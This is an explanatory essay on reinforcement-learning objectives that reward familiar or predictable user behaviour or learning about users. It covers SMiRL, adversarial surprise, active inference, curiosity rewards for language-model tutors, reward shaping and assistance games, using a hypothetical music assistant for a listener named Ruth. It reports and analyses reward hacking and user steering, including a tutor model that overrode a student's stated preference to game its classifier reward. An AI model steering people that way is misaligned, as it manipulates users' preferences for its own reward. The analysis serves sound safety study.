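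Self-defeating forecasts can be useful, but an accuracy objective works against their purpose. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) discusses forecasts of long-term unemployment. A jobseeker with a high predicted risk is more likely to get a place on a training programme, and if the programme works, they find a job sooner. Suppose the risk of long-term unemployment is 90% without the programme and 50% with it. The programme helps the jobseeker but raises the entropy of the outcome from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so a system scored on the final outcome would do better if nobody acted on its warning.

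## Rewarding familiar behaviour directly, and switching between the two aims

An accuracy objective can favour steady people, but only because they are easier to forecast. *Surprise minimisation* rewards steadiness directly. The system records the situations it has met and gets more reward for meeting similar ones again.

### How SMiRL works

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built a program on this principle. Its name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", and the idea comes from a theory in neuroscience that living things survive by keeping their surroundings predictable. Within an episode, such as one game of Tetris, the program repeats four steps:

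1. The policy selects an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
2. A *density model* estimates how common each state is from the states so far in the episode, and gives the new state a probability.
3. The reward is the logarithm of that probability.
4. The program adds the new state to its record and refits the density model.

After a batch of episodes, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. Each new episode starts with an empty record.

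For Ruth's assistant, a state might be the genre she listens to in the morning. Suppose the record contains eight jazz and two folk mornings. The assistant then receives a reward of −0.32 bits if she listens to jazz again and −2.32 bits if she listens to folk. If she listens to jazz, its share rises to nine in eleven, and the reward for jazz the next day rises slightly, to −0.29 bits. An early lead for one genre therefore reinforces itself, even if it began by chance.

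Because training counts total reward, the agent can also accept surprise now to avoid more later. In one of Berseth and colleagues' games, enemies chase the agent through a haunted house, and the doors to a safe room are in different places each time. The best policies search for the doors, which brings more surprise early in the episode and much less afterwards. SMiRL didn't explore enough to find the room until the researchers added a novelty bonus. Similarly, an assistant might play Ruth many recordings to find the one most likely to become a habit.

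### Familiar behaviour and predictable behaviour

SMiRL's reward depends on how common a state is, not on how well the system could forecast it. Suppose Ruth alternates between jazz and folk each morning. An assistant that has learned the pattern forecasts her perfectly, so an accuracy objective gives it no reason to change her. But each genre makes up half of the record, so SMiRL penalizes the assistant 1 bit every morning, and it could score more by getting her to stick to one genre.

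This result depends on how the developer defines a state. If each state covered two mornings, every state would be "jazz, then folk" and the objective would not penalise the alternation. Berseth and colleagues note that what the state includes strongly influences the agent's behaviour. Another option is to penalise the entropy rate, which is zero for a strict alternation. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) does this, but to make the agent's own behaviour predictable rather than somebody else's.

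The record can also come from a source other than the person. Berseth and colleagues filled a Tetris agent's record with boards they had chosen, such as a checkerboard, and the agent then arranged the blocks to resemble them. A company could start Ruth's record with the habits of its most profitable customers, and the system would then be rewarded for making her more like them.

People's lives also don't divide into episodes. If the record contains 900 jazz mornings and 100 folk mornings, Ruth would have to listen to folk for 800 mornings in a row before the two were equally familiar. If the record kept only the last thirty mornings, this would take about two weeks. Berseth and colleagues leave surprise minimisation without episodes to future work.

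### Stable and unstable environments

An agent that minimises surprise can take a shortcut by finding a place where nothing happens and staying there. Researchers call this the *dark room problem*. For Ruth's assistant, the dark room might be silence, because every morning looks the same if she gives up music.

Berseth and colleagues argue that the shortcut is available mainly in *stable* environments, which stay much the same unless the agent does something purposeful. In an *unstable* environment, disruptive events happen anyway, and the agent must keep acting to hold things steady. To tell the two kinds of environment apart, they compared the entropy of the states reached by a random agent, an agent trained with SMiRL and an agent trained to seek novelty. The table shows how far each trained agent's entropy differed from the random agent's.

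| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, "Defend the Line" | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, "Take Cover" | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable environment. In Tetris, for example, random play produces almost as much disorder as an agent can cause on purpose, so an agent can remove much more entropy than it can add.

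SMiRL did well in the unstable games. After 3,000 rounds of training it played Tetris almost perfectly, without any reward for the score, because avoiding unfamiliar boards meant clearing rows before the blocks piled up. Agents trained to seek novelty built more and more varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell. In Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs, while the novelty seekers got worse over time. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff braced itself at the edge when trained with SMiRL and jumped off when trained with novelty rewards.

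Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they were unstable, and they expected SMiRL to do badly in most Atari games. The results therefore show that each objective suits some environments, not that minimising surprise is better in general. If the same distinction applies to people, the pressure from SMiRL would be strongest on listeners whose habits vary most when left alone. An assistant could leave alone somebody who always plays jazz, but it would have to keep intervening to make a restless listener's choices predictable.

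### Steady habits in a simulated office

Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, applied SMiRL to the behaviour of simulated office workers. Each day a controller receives the utility's electricity prices and sets its own hourly prices for the workers, who shift their consumption in response. The simulation imitates a real office game in which workers compete for prizes by keeping their energy costs low at the controller's prices.

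The state is the workers' consumption in each hour of the day. A reward for familiar states is therefore a reward for workers who use energy in the same way from one day to the next. The controller's total reward is

combined reward = energy reward + α × SMiRL reward,

where the energy reward is for a low bill from the utility and α is a weight. For each hour, the density model is a normal distribution with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the days so far. If consumption in that hour is s, the hour contributes

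−log σ − (s − μ)²/(2σ²)

to the SMiRL reward. Suppose consumption between two and three o'clock averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10. That hour then contributes −2.3 if the workers use 100 units and −4.3 if they use 120. If they become steadier and the standard deviation falls to 5, an ordinary day contributes −1.6, but a day with 120 units contributes −9.6. The steadier people become, the more a departure from routine costs the controller.

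| Weight α | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 (energy reward only) | Converged after about 110,000 steps |
| 0.01 | No significant benefit |
| 0.12 (best) | Converged after about 50,000 steps, with the same energy reward |
| 0.25 and above | Worse than the energy reward alone |

At the best weight, consumption also had lower entropy throughout training than with the energy reward alone. Arnold and colleagues suggest that higher weights did worse because too much surprise minimisation hinders exploration. The faster learning fits their view that people's energy use is predictable enough for a controller to exploit. But each step is a simulated day, so even 50,000 steps would take about 137 years in a real office.

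The controller achieved this steadiness by moving consumption to just before the high-price hours, which created a new peak. This kept the building's bill low, but if many buildings did the same, the peaks would be bad for the grid. Arnold and colleagues attribute the new peak to a penalty they had left out of the reward rather than to SMiRL itself, and propose rewarding the controller for spreading consumption across the cheaper hours. They are probably right that the energy reward is partly responsible, since the controller without SMiRL also moved consumption out of the expensive hours. The SMiRL reward made the pattern more consistent from day to day.

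They also present stability as a benefit to the workers, who would otherwise have to make sense of an unstable system. That is plausible for prices. But the density model pools all days, so a controller whose workers tended to go home early on Fridays would score higher if Fridays looked like Mondays. The simulation doesn't show whether people would resent this, or whether their preferences would change, because the simulated workers only respond to prices.

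There seems to have been no live trial since. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Energy Pricing in Office Demand Response*, a paper from later in 2021 on the same office game, still used 500 simulated people. A Berkeley dissertation on this work, *Developing and Deploying Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning Techniques with Applications in Energy Systems*, lists surprise minimisation among its methods but contains only a plan for an experiment with a learning controller. The two office experiments it reports compared ways of displaying energy use and measured how long savings lasted after a trial ended.

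### Two policies that take turns

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) combines the two aims to avoid both the dark room and the noisy TV. Two policies, Explore and Control, take turns operating the same agent, each for a set number of steps. Control earns the SMiRL reward for what the agent observes during its turn. Explore earns the negative of Control's total, so it does best by leaving the agent in situations that are surprising and that Control can't easily make familiar.

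To explain why this helps, Fickinger and colleagues split the entropy of what an agent observes:

entropy of observations = average noise within each state + entropy of the states visited.

An agent that maximises the whole sum favours noisy states. In the paper's model, its best policy doubles the time spent in a state for each extra bit of noise there, so a room with 3 bits of noise gets eight times as much time as a room with none. But if Control can always get from a noisy room to a quiet one, Explore gains nothing from the noise and does best by varying where it leaves the agent. The paper proves that the agent then visits somewhere near every state, assuming that every state has a quiet state within a fixed number of steps and that the agent can travel between the two with certainty in both directions.

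In mazes with quiet rooms and rooms of flashing lights, Control first learned to go to a quiet room. Explore learned to take the agent back to the lights, and Control then learned to lock the door. The combined method explored more rooms than either SMiRL, which stayed in quiet rooms or turned to face the wall, or a novelty seeker, which was distracted by the lights. Trained without any reward for the score, the combined method also beat four other methods in three of four Atari games.

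Nobody tested this on people, so we can only infer its effect on Ruth. Suppose Explore selects her recordings one week and Control the next. Explore gains nothing from erratic choices during its own week, since only Control's week counts. It would have to unsettle Ruth in a way that lasts, perhaps by introducing her to a genre that makes her old favourites seem dull. Control would try to settle her again, and would gain from measures that Explore could not easily undo. Persuading her to cancel her folk festival ticket might be the equivalent of locking the door.

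The method's protection against noise could therefore direct the pressure towards more lasting changes in Ruth. The proof is little reassurance here, because no assistant can be certain of returning her to an earlier state, such as the one she was in before she heard a song.

### Letting the environment decide the direction

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed turns with a choice before each episode. Their agent will either maximise or minimise surprise for the whole episode. To learn which is better, it scores each direction by

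|entropy of the states reached − entropy under random actions| / |entropy under random actions|.

The agent usually picks the aim with the higher average score but sometimes tries the other. A random agent can't respond to what happens, so Hugessen and colleagues treat a large difference from it, up or down, as evidence of control.

In a maze where nothing else moved, the adaptive agent chose to maximise surprise and found the goal, while an agent that only minimised surprise stood still. In Tetris, the adaptive agent chose to minimise surprise and learned to survive. In a third game, the agent could catch butterflies that flew about at random. Catching them made the scene more predictable, so agents that minimised surprise caught butterflies and agents that maximised it avoided them.

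The adaptive agent's choice in the butterfly game depended on how crowded the map was. With few butterflies on a large map, a random agent caught hardly any, so removing them made the biggest difference, and the adaptive agent caught almost all of them. With many butterflies, even a random agent caught a lot, so avoiding them made the biggest difference. The adaptive agent did that and got a low score. At densities in between, it switched back and forth.

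Applied to people, again by inference, the same rule could push two listeners in opposite directions. Suppose an assistant measures the entropy of the genres each person plays, first with random recommendations and then with the lowest and highest entropy it can bring about:

| Listener | Random recommendations | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Direction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who plays most of what she is offered | 2 bits | 0.5 bits | 2.5 bits | Less surprise |
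| Her neighbour, who nearly always plays jazz | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | More surprise |

The assistant would make Ruth more settled and her neighbour less so, regardless of what either of them wants. The score is close to a measure of influence as Carroll and colleagues define it, except that the baseline is random recommendations instead of doing nothing. An assistant that maximised it would therefore favour whichever direction let it change each person more.

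Hugessen and colleagues' results also suggest that control over entropy is an unreliable guide to what is worth doing. In simplified versions of the Atari games Seaquest and Space Invaders, agents trained on the real score reached about the same entropy as random agents, so neither raising nor lowering entropy was a good substitute for the score. Results can also vary between implementations. SMiRL did well in Fickinger and colleagues' tests on Freeway, a game about crossing a road, but the surprise-minimising agent that Hugessen and colleagues trained with a different algorithm scored zero. This makes it harder to predict from games what either method would do with a person.

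### Expected free energy

Active inference, the theory of perception and action mentioned earlier, combines the two aims in a single formula. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) credits the formula to Friston and colleagues in 2015. In the form given by *Mind Dreamer* (2026), the expected free energy of a policy is

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences),

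and the agent favours policies with a low G. The second term expresses preferences as probabilities, so an outcome that the agent "prefers" is one to which it assigns a high probability in advance. According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), the agent reasons backwards from these outcomes to the policies most likely to bring them about, and the whole quantity works much like a reward function.

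Suppose the assistant can offer Ruth a jazz recording that she always plays or the choral mass, which she will either always play or always skip. The assistant initially thinks she is equally likely to play or skip the mass, so offering it once would provide 1 bit of information. The scores below are −G, so higher is better.

| Preferred outcome | Score for jazz | Score for the mass |
|---|---|---|
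| She plays 90% of recordings | −0.15 bits | −0.74 bits |
| She plays 70% of recordings | −0.51 bits | −0.13 bits |

The assistant never offers the mass under the stronger preference for plays. Under the weaker one, it offers the mass once and then has nothing more to learn from it.

The pressure on Ruth depends on where the preferred probabilities come from. If the company assigns high preferred probabilities to plays, the second term rewards engagement. If the assistant takes the probabilities from her past listening, the second term becomes a SMiRL reward and favours keeping her as she was. If every outcome has the same preferred probability, only the information gain affects the assistant's choice.

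The information term can also be the same for every policy, in which case it cannot guide action. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that this happens in a standard class of models. The earlier Kalman filter example belongs to this class as long as the assistant can't change how fast Ruth's taste drifts or how noisy her answers are. If some questions get clearer answers than others, the term can guide action again.

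An agent may move from one aim to the other without a built-in switch. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes a method called PRIME, which seeks information about how its environment works. Once that information runs out, PRIME starts minimising surprise. It might therefore begin by studying how often Ruth switches genres. Once it knew the rate, it would do better to keep her from switching or to avoid situations in which she might.

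## Language models rewarded for learning about their users

Ruth's assistant has mostly had to learn from plays and skips, but a chatbot can also ask questions. Several research groups have trained language models with a reward for learning what their users are like. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions of this reward on the same task, so its results are direct evidence of how the form of the objective affects how a model treats a user.

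### A teacher and two types of student

In their teaching experiment, one language model plays a teacher explaining a topic such as the respiratory system. Another plays a student who learns best through either hands-on activities or stories, but the teacher isn't told which. After each exchange, a third model, the classifier, reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability of each learning style. The teacher receives an added reward calculated from these probabilities, and the classifier stays fixed during training. A fourth model scores the whole conversation at the end. The baseline is a teacher trained on that score alone.

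Wan and colleagues give two reasons for adding a reward at every turn. First, a single score at the end doesn't show which early question helped. Second, if most users want the same thing, a model that suits the majority already does well on average, so finding out what the others want would raise its average score only a little.

Suppose the teacher begins by asking how the student likes to learn, and the student says "through stories". The classifier might then raise its probability that the student prefers stories from 50% to 90%, and the teacher earns a reward for the improvement. A teacher that started with hands-on activities might never have learned of this preference.

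### Six ways to calculate the reward

Three of the six rewards depend on the classifier's belief after each exchange:

- *Accuracy* is the probability the classifier gives to the student's true style, minus what it would give by guessing.
- *Entropy* is how far the belief's entropy is below its maximum, so it rewards certainty.
- *Information gain* is the divergence of the new belief from the old one.

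The other three rewards are *differenced*, meaning that they are based on the change since the previous exchange in accuracy, the logarithm of accuracy and entropy, respectively. The next table shows all six rewards for four changes in the probability of the true style, using base-2 logarithms and counting later rewards in full.

| Added reward | 50% to 90% | Stays at 90% | 50% to 10% | 90% to 10% |
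|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Information gain | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 2.54 |
| Differenced accuracy | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Differenced log accuracy | 0.85 | 0 | −2.32 | −3.17 |
| Differenced entropy | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

The accuracy rewards are *grounded*, because calculating them requires the student's true style. Entropy and information gain are *ungrounded*, so they reward the teacher equally whether the classifier is 90% sure of the right style or the wrong one.

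If the classifier's output swings from 90% to 10% and back, information gain adds up to 5.07 bits, while each differenced reward adds up to zero. Gross and net gain differed in the same way when Ruth's taste drifted.

### Better personalisation, often worse conversations

An automated judge compared each teacher's conversations with the baseline's. It judged separately how well the teacher had adapted to the student's true style and how good the conversation was overall. These are the shares of comparisons that each teacher won, so 50% means no better than the baseline:

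| Added reward | Personalisation | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Differenced accuracy | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Differenced log accuracy | 74% | 57.5% |
| Information gain | 74% | 33% |
| Entropy | 48.25% | 64.75% |

Only differenced log accuracy beat the baseline on both measures. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Wan and colleagues say their method personalises conversations "all while maintaining conversation quality". This claim is fair for differenced log accuracy but not for the method in general.

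Undifferenced accuracy also improved personalisation, but it prolonged the conversations. The table of rewards suggests that this happened because the teacher keeps earning points after the classifier has identified the right style. Once the classifier is 90% sure, each further exchange earns another 0.40, so ten unnecessary exchanges earn 4 points. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, describes how a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. Differencing removes this bonus because an exchange that doesn't change the classifier's belief earns nothing.

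### "Controlling behavior"

The entropy teacher beat the baseline on personalisation in 48.25% of comparisons, an average of 96% with one type of student and 0.5% with the other. In one conversation, a student said they preferred stories, and the teacher insisted on hands-on activities anyway. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to the teacher trying to make the classifier label every student as the same type.

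The classifier reads the teacher's side of the conversation as well as the student's, so a lesson full of activities may look like a lesson with a hands-on student, particularly if the student goes along with it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process riggable, because the teacher can choose which answer the classifier gives.

In the first version of the paper, the judge preferred the entropy teacher's conversations to the baseline's about two times in three, even though the entropy teacher ignored the wishes of one type of student. That lead seems unreliable, because on the project page for a later version, differenced log accuracy ranks above every other added reward on quality. Still, a company that checked only whether its chatbot's conversations read well could easily miss this kind of steering.

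The information-gain results in the paper's appendix complicate the explanation. This reward doesn't use a true label either, yet the teacher trained on it personalised about as well as the teachers rewarded for accuracy. So the lack of a true label makes steering possible but not inevitable.

Timing may be part of the reason. An entropy reward gives the teacher 0.53 bits for every exchange after which the classifier is 90% confident. A teacher that uses its first exchange for an open question may delay that confidence and lose 0.53 bits that it could have received by starting with activities. With information gain, the teacher receives the same 0.53 bits whether the classifier becomes confident after the first exchange or the second, so asking reduces the reward little or not at all. This possible explanation doesn't account for the low quality of the information-gain teacher's conversations.

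### Potential-based shaping

Wan and colleagues justify the differenced rewards with a theorem about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can easily go wrong. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A bicycle-riding robot that was rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles instead.

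In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which the learner multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait. Moving towards the goal then earns a reward, and moving away takes it back.

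The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, as the entropies did for net information gain. Over n steps, with each reward discounted, the total is

γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The potential of the first state is the same whatever the learner does. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's total and cannot change which policy is best.

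Eck and colleagues later extended the theorem to potentials that depend on a belief instead of a state, which is the version that Wan and colleagues use. The potential is then the classifier's accuracy, log accuracy or certainty, and the reward is the discounted change in it. The three undifferenced rewards don't have this form, so the theorem doesn't protect them. (Log accuracy strictly needs an extra assumption, because it has no lower bound as the probability of the true style approaches zero.)

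### When the conversation ends

Wan and colleagues state the objective as a sum over an endless conversation, but lessons are finite. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total after ten exchanges still includes 60% of the final potential, whereas after a hundred it would include 0.6%. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the same formula for finite tasks and points out that the last state depends on the policy, so the best policy with shaping may differ from the best one without it.

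The remainder matters most when the reward is ungrounded. Suppose a student prefers stories but is vague about it, and the teacher earns differenced entropy with no discounting:

| Teacher's approach | Score for the lesson | Classifier's final belief | Total added reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, then tells stories | 0.80 | 70% stories | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Insists on activities | 0.60 | 90% activities | 0.53 | 1.13 |

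Telling stories makes the lesson better, but the teacher gets a higher total reward by insisting on activities. Because the reward is based on changes in certainty, the teacher is no longer rewarded repeatedly for the same certainty, but it can still be rewarded once for reaching it.

Forbes and colleagues describe Grześ's 2017 solution of setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Suppose the probability of the true style rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, where the lesson ends. The accuracy potentials are 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so the teacher normally earns 0.2 twice. If the final potential is zero, it earns 0.2 for the first exchange and loses 0.2 on the second. The total is zero, as it would be for any other lesson that began at even odds. In the table above, both added rewards would also come to zero, and telling stories would score higher, at 0.80 to 0.60.

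*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this zero as necessary for the guarantee in tasks that end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly more general condition, that whatever remains at the end must not depend on the learner's actions. The guarantee therefore holds for the differenced rewards in a real conversation only if the program cancels the final belief in some such way.

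Developers may have a reason not to set the final potential to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that doing so gives every unsuccessful attempt the same total, however close it came to the goal. That paper gives up the guarantee and keeps the final potential so that its agents learn faster. With a grounded reward, a developer might welcome the remainder, since it favours conversations that end with a correct belief about the student. But it also changes the goal, so the teacher could gain by spending the last few minutes confirming the student's learning style instead of finishing the lesson.

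Forbes and colleagues developed ways to convert almost any intrinsic reward into a form that leaves the best policies unchanged, provided the reward doesn't depend on the agent's future actions. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. A developer could probably convert information gain the same way, so that the teacher would have no long-run incentive to keep changing the classifier's predictions.

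### The theorem also protects a bad goal

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. In the teaching experiment, the model that scored each conversation did not account for the student's learning style. The baseline teacher learned to score highly with a style it called "role-playing video", which suited neither type of student. If that was the best policy for the original reward, shaping that satisfied the theorem would not change that.

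This makes the personalisation results harder to explain. Wan and colleagues suggest that shaping merely helps the model learn. But if the original reward doesn't depend on the student's style, a fully trained teacher has no reason to adapt to it. The improvement must therefore come from something the theorem doesn't cover, such as training that ended before the model reached the best policy, or the leftover reward for the final belief.

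Wan and colleagues' explanation fits their other experiment better. In it, a health adviser asks a simulated user about things like age, personality and injuries, then recommends an exercise strategy. The adviser earns the final reward only if it recommends the strategy determined by the user's profile. They report that it succeeded 54% of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after training on the final reward alone, and up to 87.5% with an added reward for learning about the user. They think the baseline memorised links between superficial details and strategies, while the other advisers learned to ask questions that distinguished between users.

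Silva notes in *deepmind curio*, a review of the later version, that differenced entropy reached about 84% on this task. An ungrounded reward therefore did nearly as well as a grounded one. The final reward probably explains this, because an adviser that led the classifier to the wrong profile would tend to recommend the wrong exercise and lose that reward.

The same reasoning applies to a music service. If the company rewards the assistant for minutes of listening, the best way to increase them may be to give Ruth a jazz habit. In that case, adding a perfectly shaped reward for learning her tastes doesn't change the best policy, though the assistant may find it sooner.

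### The source of the true label

Grounding worked here because each student's true style came from a profile that the teacher could not change. Real users like Ruth have no such profile, so a company that wanted to train on them would need a substitute. Depending on the substitute it chose, the pressure on users' preferences could return.

If the company took Ruth's statement at the end of the conversation as the truth, an assistant that talked her into saying "jazz" would change both the label and the classifier's prediction, and would get a full score for accuracy. If the company used her answer from before the conversation, the assistant couldn't change the label, but it might hold her to an old preference, as Charlie's therapy chatbot might.

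Wan and colleagues assume that a user's type stays fixed during the conversation, so their experiment shows a model steering a lesson and a classifier but cannot show whether it would change what the user wants. A real student might come to enjoy the activities, object to them more firmly, or leave.

The simulated students may also have been unusually easy to steer. Silva found that in the sample conversations they tended to agree with whatever the teacher suggested. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues report in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* that language models playing people often drift from their assigned personas and contradict what they said earlier. A student who starts out wanting stories and ends up happy with activities might have yielded to the teacher or lost track of the role.

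Using an automated judge adds further uncertainty. The gap between 96% and 0.5% is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the judge, but the difference between 57.5% and 50% on quality is less certain. I think the experiment is strong evidence that an ungrounded reward can produce steering, but weak evidence about how people would respond.

### Other rewards for knowing the user

Other projects limit the reward a model can earn by questioning people. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards each question for the number of pieces of information it draws out, up to a cap, and adds an estimate of how well the conversation will go from there. The cap stops one very productive question from dominating the training. A length penalty counters the incentive to prolong the conversation. A question that yields nothing scores below the average for that point in the conversation.

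*RPS* (2026) trains a model to select prompts that bring out information a user hasn't volunteered. Its reward is grounded, since it measures how much closer the model's estimate has moved to the user's true information. The reward is also normalised so that it doesn't shrink as the estimate improves. For example, if it were the share of the remaining gap that a question closed, going from two missing facts to one would earn as much as going from ten to five. Normalising helps training continue into the later stages, but it also means the model is still rewarded for extracting the last things a person has left unsaid. The model may therefore gain by getting the person to disclose facts, though not by changing them.

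People also differ in how much questioning they want. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) includes these preferences in its reward. Some of its users dislike all questions, some will answer only at the start, and some answer only multiple-choice questions. An agent loses points if it keeps questioning a user who wanted to answer only at the start. This penalty discourages asking, but it doesn't measure whether a question is worth asking, which depends on whether the answer would improve a decision.

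A developer can also reward knowledge of the user without giving the model a reason to steer the conversation. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), a model works with a simulated user over several sessions and writes notes after each one. A judge rewards notes that include every preference the user insisted on and no invented ones. Notes written after a session cannot change what the user said in it, so the influence condition fails and the reward creates no pressure on the user during the session. If the developer also used the score to train what the model says during the session, the model could score higher by keeping the user's preferences few and simple, because they would be easier to record.

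Most of this work relies on simulated users. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a model for personalisation through conversations with a simulated user. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses real people's conversations, but it rewards the model for answers that suit the user, not for learning about them. For each recorded request, the model generates several answers, and a reward model scores them against a description of that user's persona. If past conversations suggest that the user likes statistics, answers with statistics score higher.

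The user doesn't react to these candidate answers before they are scored, so the model can't raise its score by changing her in that step. Her persona is more open to the model's influence because it comes from her long-term interactions. If a chatbot had given Ruth statistics for months and she had come to expect them, her persona would include that expectation, and the next round of training would reward the model for meeting it.

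## Learning preferences as a means: assistance games

The language models in the teaching experiments earned points for learning about the user. In an *assistance game*, a machine is instead rewarded for how well the outcome satisfies the person's preferences, so learning about her increases its reward only if it leads to better decisions.

### A shared reward and a private preference

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game for a person and a robot. The person's preference is a set of numbers called θ, which never changes. She knows θ from the start, but the robot does not. Both know the *prior*, which is how probable each value of θ was before the game began. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions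 and θ.

In an assistance game, the robot earns its reward when the human gets hers, which is different from copying her goal. A robot that watched her make coffee every morning and copied her goal would make coffee for itself.

The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, even though it doesn't explicitly reward either. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first chooses to make two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot then chooses to make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

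Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. On her turn, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the robot sees two staples, it will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore give up 0.02 on her turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated this kind of teaching on a grid where some places were more valuable than others. Across 500 randomly drawn preferences, the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that only sought the highest reward. A person's choices may therefore differ from her ordinary tastes when she knows a machine is learning from them. Ruth might play a whole folk album she only half likes to get more folk recommendations. An assistant that took this for ordinary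 listening would overestimate how much she likes the album.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell treats the 2016 model as one formal version of a broader class of assistance games, in which the person knows the goal and the machine has to learn it by interacting with her.

### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it:

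value of information = expected reward when choosing after the answer − expected reward when choosing now.

A machine that maximises the shared reward asks a question when this value is greater than the cost of asking.

Suppose the assistant can play Ruth jazz or folk. The one she wants this morning is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The assistant can ask her first, and she will answer truthfully, but the interruption lowers the payoff by 0.1.

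| Confidence that she wants jazz | Reward for playing jazz now | Value of the answer | Reward for asking first | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.97 bits |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.29 bits |

At 60% confidence, the expected benefit of an answer is four times the burden of asking, so the assistant asks. At 95%, the benefit is only half the burden, so the assistant plays jazz without asking. At 90%, the two options are equally good.

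Suppose the assistant has no idea whether Ruth would rather have been born in another century. If the answer would not affect anything the assistant does, the value of information is zero, but the information-gain reward for learning it would still be one bit.

A relevant answer has no value if it can't change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant is 85% sure that Ruth wants jazz, but she is half asleep and her answers are right only 80% of the time. If she says "folk", the assistant's confidence in jazz falls to 59%, so it still plays jazz. It would play jazz whichever answer she gave, so the question has no value, although the expected information gain is 0.15 bits.

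The value of an answer also depends on how many decisions it will improve. If Ruth will want the same genre for thirty mornings and the assistant has no other way to find out which, then even at 95% confidence the answer is worth 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, which easily justifies interrupting her once.

The assistant's reward comes from the recording, not from Ruth's answer. It therefore doesn't gain by keeping her unsettled, even though her answers are worth more when it is less sure. For a single morning, it can expect a reward of 0.90 if it starts out 60% sure and 0.95 if it starts out 95% sure, so making her harder to predict would lower that reward. This is an advantage over a gross information-gain reward, which can rise when a preference keeps changing. The advantage would disappear if a developer rewarded the assistant for the value of each answer, because it could then earn 0.4 by unsettling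 Ruth and asking again.

### When to ask

The usual alternative to an assistance game is *reward learning*, in which one part of a system estimates what the person wants and another part then acts on the estimate. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, and his colleagues compared the two approaches in a paper, and Shah explained the comparison on the podcast TalkRL.

In the main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. A robot in an assistance game can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and then add it. The robot doesn't need the answer until the crust is ready, so it loses nothing by waiting to ask. A reward-learning system can't make this plan, because it has to finish learning before it acts.

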